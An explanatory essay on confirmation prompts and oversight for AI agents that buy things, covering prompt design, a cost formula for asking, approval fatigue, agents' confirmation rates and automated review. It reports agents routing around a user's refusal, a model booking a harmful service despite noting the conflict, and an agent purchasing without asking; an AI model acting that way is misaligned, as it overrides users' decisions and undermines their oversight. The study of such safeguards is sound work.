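A prompt that reads "Allow the agent to click Start free trial?" gives the firm almost nothing to judge. If the contract continues month to month after the first year, a useful prompt would be:

> You asked for September's report and a message when October's is out. To continue, I would start a 7-day trial. You would pay nothing today, then $49 a month from October 8 for at least 12 months, or $588 in total. After that, the subscription renews every month until you cancel. If you cancel by October 7, you won't be charged. Under the terms, any dispute goes to private arbitration. I found no earlier subscription with this seller.

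The last line matters more when the agent retries the $30 order. The agent should then tell the user in the prompt that it ordered the same report a few minutes ago and got no reply, so the firm may be about to buy it twice.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) propose four rules for approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The prompt should repeat the user's original instruction word for word. It should show the exact action as recorded by trusted software, not as described by the agent, and the software should check again if the details change. It should state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Finally, the user should be able to check each claim, and the prompt should show where evidence is missing. For example, if the agent couldn't find the renewal terms, the prompt should include that fact.

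Researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions, in tasks involving email, documents and procurement.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
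| The action, the instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests.

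The facts a confirmation prompt needs are often spread over several pages. The 12-month minimum may be on the second page and the button that commits the user on the fifth, and a model that has read both may not connect them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks in which each page was harmless on its own but the combination was not. In one, a client's record said that she was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the agent's task was to book her into a 40 °C hot tub.

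General-purpose models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning and confirmed anyway in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made the booking in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of their five configurations also left much of the harmless work undone. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced the safety limits with budget limits. It is therefore safer for the software to record prices and terms as the agent finds them and put them in the prompt than to rely on the model to remember them at checkout.

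The prompt must also make clear what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. If the user refuses one trial, the agent might start another with a different supplier. An option such as "no subscriptions for this task" would prevent that.

### When a question is worth asking

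The simple rule pL > c, where p is the chance that the user would object, L the loss and c the cost of asking, assumes that a user who is asked always catches the problem. Let d be the chance that they do, and let L be the loss that remains after any refund. Asking is then worthwhile when

d × p × L > c.

Suppose the chance of a problem is p = 2%, the loss from it is L = $40, and the cost of interrupting the user is c = $0.50. If the user always catches the problem when asked (d = 1), asking saves $0.80 on average, so the agent should ask. If the user catches it half the time (d = 0.5), asking saves only $0.40, which is less than the cost of the interruption. Asking breaks even at d = 0.625.

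These numbers are only illustrative, but Hossain and colleagues' results show how much the prompt can matter. Their volunteers caught 45% of bad requests with the short description and about 76% with the fullest prompt. At those rates, asking would be worth $0.36 here with the short description, which fails the test, and $0.61 with the fullest prompt, which passes.

The formula leaves out the cost of users refusing something they wanted. With the fullest prompt, volunteers refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If each such refusal costs the user $2 in lost time, that adds about $0.28 to the cost of each question, which is enough to reverse the answer again. Half of the experiment's requests were bad, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most shoppers do.

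The hardest number to estimate is d. The agent can read L from the price and terms, although a refund may be uncertain. It can estimate p from the user's earlier answers, and c from how long people take to reply. But when a user says yes, the agent can't tell whether they read the prompt. A company can measure d only by showing people requests it knows are bad and counting how many they refuse. The result also depends on how many other prompts those people have already seen.

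The uncertainty hardly matters for the data service's trial. With p = 10% and L = $588, asking saves an average of $2.94 even if the user catches the problem only one time in twenty. At that same rate, asking about a $40 purchase with p = 2% would save an average of four cents.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The company has published unusually detailed figures on it, all from coding work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, which careful users would approve too.

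In a controlled experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the $40 example, a catch rate of 17% would make a question worth about 14 cents, and a rate of 5% would make it worth four cents. Besides taking a few seconds, each unnecessary question therefore makes the next one less effective. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a person may look harder at a $588 charge to their own card than at a line of code. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with automated ones.

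Users often turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

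Programmers can reduce permission prompts by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox can't make a purchase harmless, because the seller and the bank are outside it. But it can spare the user questions about files and searches, so that a question about money stands out.

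A saved approval means the agent asks fewer questions, but it may cover more than the user intended. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, approval for a website can last for one turn or one conversation, and companies can let staff save an "Always allow" setting. An agent allowed to use a shop's website should still need separate permission to place an order.

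### How reliably agents stop to ask

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in testing, the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that called for it, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate because of problems with the test. Operator, the agent that bought Fowler's eggs without asking, scored 90.8% or 92.1% overall, depending on the model behind it.

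A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported financial-transaction scores of 0.98 for Sol and Terra and 1.00 for Luna. All three models scored 0.93 or 0.94 for general confirmations. It isn't clear which category a $0 trial with a later charge would fall into.

A score of 0.98 sounds high, but an agent that makes many purchases has many chances to fail. If it skipped the question 2% of the time, independently on each purchase, the chance of at least one unapproved purchase in 50 would be

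1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

OpenAI's test cases may be harder or easier than ordinary shopping, so the scores don't predict how often an agent will ask before ordinary purchases. They show why a payment tool that cannot run without approval is safer than a model trained to ask. The scores are also based on whether the agent asked, so a question that omits the 12-month minimum would presumably count as a success.

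Developers can adjust when OpenAI's models request the user's confirmation. The GPT-5.6 models follow both OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions and the developer's confirmation policy. A developer could therefore tell the model to treat any form that stores a card as a purchase, whatever the amount due that day.

Newer models can also make questions less disruptive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This lowers c because the whole task no longer stops. The user still depends on the model to recognise that a free trial is consequential.

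### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan compared writing rules in advance with two other ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, all Americans, supervised the simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were extras, such as a $25 lounge pass.

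One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed each action beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules set in advance |
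|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the second did not. People completed nearly all of the necessary actions under every design.

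Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules seldom determined whether an action went ahead. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulation, participants had said what the assistant should do in similar cases. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule, and they approved the action in 24 of them.

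The experiment can't show that writing rules makes people careless, because the designs differed in several ways at once, including how many prompts people saw and which ones. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who did see them may have been more willing to agree. That could help explain the high approval rates in the last column, but not the lower blocking rate, which includes every action that a "never" rule stopped.

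Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. Among the original participants alone, the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less than approval of every action, but only 16 of those people were in the rules group. Nobody was spending real money, and the session took about 11 minutes. People might set firmer rules after paying for a lounge pass they didn't want. We also can't learn much from the automated review result about how often a model misses a bad purchase, because this one caught all seven unrequested actions and any failures came from the people it asked.

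The four categories were broad, which gave people a good reason to choose "ask". A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass and the insurance, but also the airport ride. A price limit would have done worse, since the necessary ride cost more than either extra. To allow the ride but block the extras, the rule would have to refer to the task, for example by letting the agent pay only for things the user had named.

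### Sorting tools by what they can do

Rules like these work only if the software can identify which tools spend money. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It uses a Claude model to classify each tool from its name, description and inputs, and applies the user's rules when the agent calls that tool. The experiment with people didn't use this program, so the program's mistakes could not have affected the results above.

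Three people labelled 120 tools by what each tool could do, such as read, send, delete or spend. Yan used 20 to refine the instructions and tested the program on the other 100. The program's labels matched the people's exactly for 69.0% of those tools, and its main label was right for 90.0%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the program might do better on an ordinary collection.

In a simulation across all the types of action, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the program interrupted from 4% to 7%. Most of the errors remained because the model made them with high confidence, so they were not sent to the user.

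The program classifies tools rather than individual calls, so a browser tool that clicks buttons gets the same label whether the click opens a menu or starts a subscription. For web purchases, the gate therefore also has to examine the page or the payment request.

### Approving a plan at once

An agent can combine several questions by presenting a plan. For the September report, it might propose spending up to $35, starting no subscriptions and checking daily for October's report. The firm would answer once, and the agent would ask again only if it couldn't keep to the plan.

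Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may find a plan easier to judge, or plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Users may also reject a plan because they want a small change, so the figures don't prove that people catch more mistakes when they review plans.

Combining questions can make small risks worth raising. If one prompt covers several purchases, asking is worthwhile when

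d × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …) > c.

Suppose a job involves ten $10 purchases, each with a 2% chance that the user would object. Asking about one purchase saves at most 20 cents on average, less than the 50-cent cost of asking. Asking once about all ten could save $2, so it is worthwhile if the user catches more than a quarter of the problems. But a long list takes longer to read and makes a bad item easier to miss.

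The agent usually writes its plan before it reaches the checkout, so it may not know about fees or a minimum term. Approval of the plan can replace the final confirmation only if the plan sets firm limits that ordinary code can check. If the user has only approved "get the report", the agent still doesn't know which charges or terms the user would accept.

### Delays, notices and cancellation

An agent can announce a purchase and go ahead after a delay unless the user objects. Yan suggests a short countdown of this kind for reversible actions. An hour's delay wouldn't matter to the firm when buying September's report, but someone booking a flight might end up paying a higher fare.

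A delay of this kind treats silence as agreement, much as an automatic renewal does. It protects only a user who sees the message in time. If the firm reads half its messages within an hour, a one-hour countdown halves d before anyone has judged the purchase. The agent should not use such a countdown for a 12-month contract on a Friday evening.

A cooling-off period after the purchase gives the user longer to decide, but it exists only if the law or the seller provides one. The 14-day cancellation rights in Europe and Britain belong to consumers, so a firm can't count on them. An agent could help its user by choosing a seller that allows free returns when prices are similar.

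The agent can also buy first and tell the user immediately, which works when cancelling is easy and the user loses little by it. The table compares the average saving from asking first with that from sending a notice, after subtracting the cost of the user's attention. The calculation uses a 10% chance that the user objects. It counts a question as costing 50 cents and catching 76% of problems, and a notice as costing 10 cents and catching 50% in time for a full refund.

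| Purchase | Ask first | Notify afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $12 item with free returns | $0.41 | $0.50 |
| Trial with a $588 minimum | $44.19 | $29.30 |

These figures are invented too, but the pattern is likely to hold. A notice is better for small purchases that the user can easily reverse, because it interrupts less. For the trial, missing the message would be far worse than having to answer a question. A notice is useless for a data file if the seller gives no refunds after the download.

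### Automated review

A second model or program can check each action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, checks every tool call and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

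In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

OpenAI's results also favour review, but the benefit depends on the agent. On an internal test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 22.0% of the time without automated review and 4.3% with it. GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve, with rates of 2.4% and 1.8%.

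These tests mostly concern plainly harmful actions, and unwanted purchases often aren't plainly harmful. An automated reviewer can detect that nobody asked for a lounge pass, but not whether this traveller would enjoy one. Automated review therefore works better for flagging purchases for a person to check than for approving them on that person's behalf.

Even then, the user may say yes to something they didn't ask for, as participants did 46% of the time in Yan's automated-review group. A stricter system could leave every unrequested extra out of the order and mention it at the end, as with the $15 spreadsheet. The user would then get the extra only by choosing it. The September report would arrive without the trial, and the firm could read about the subscription when it had time.
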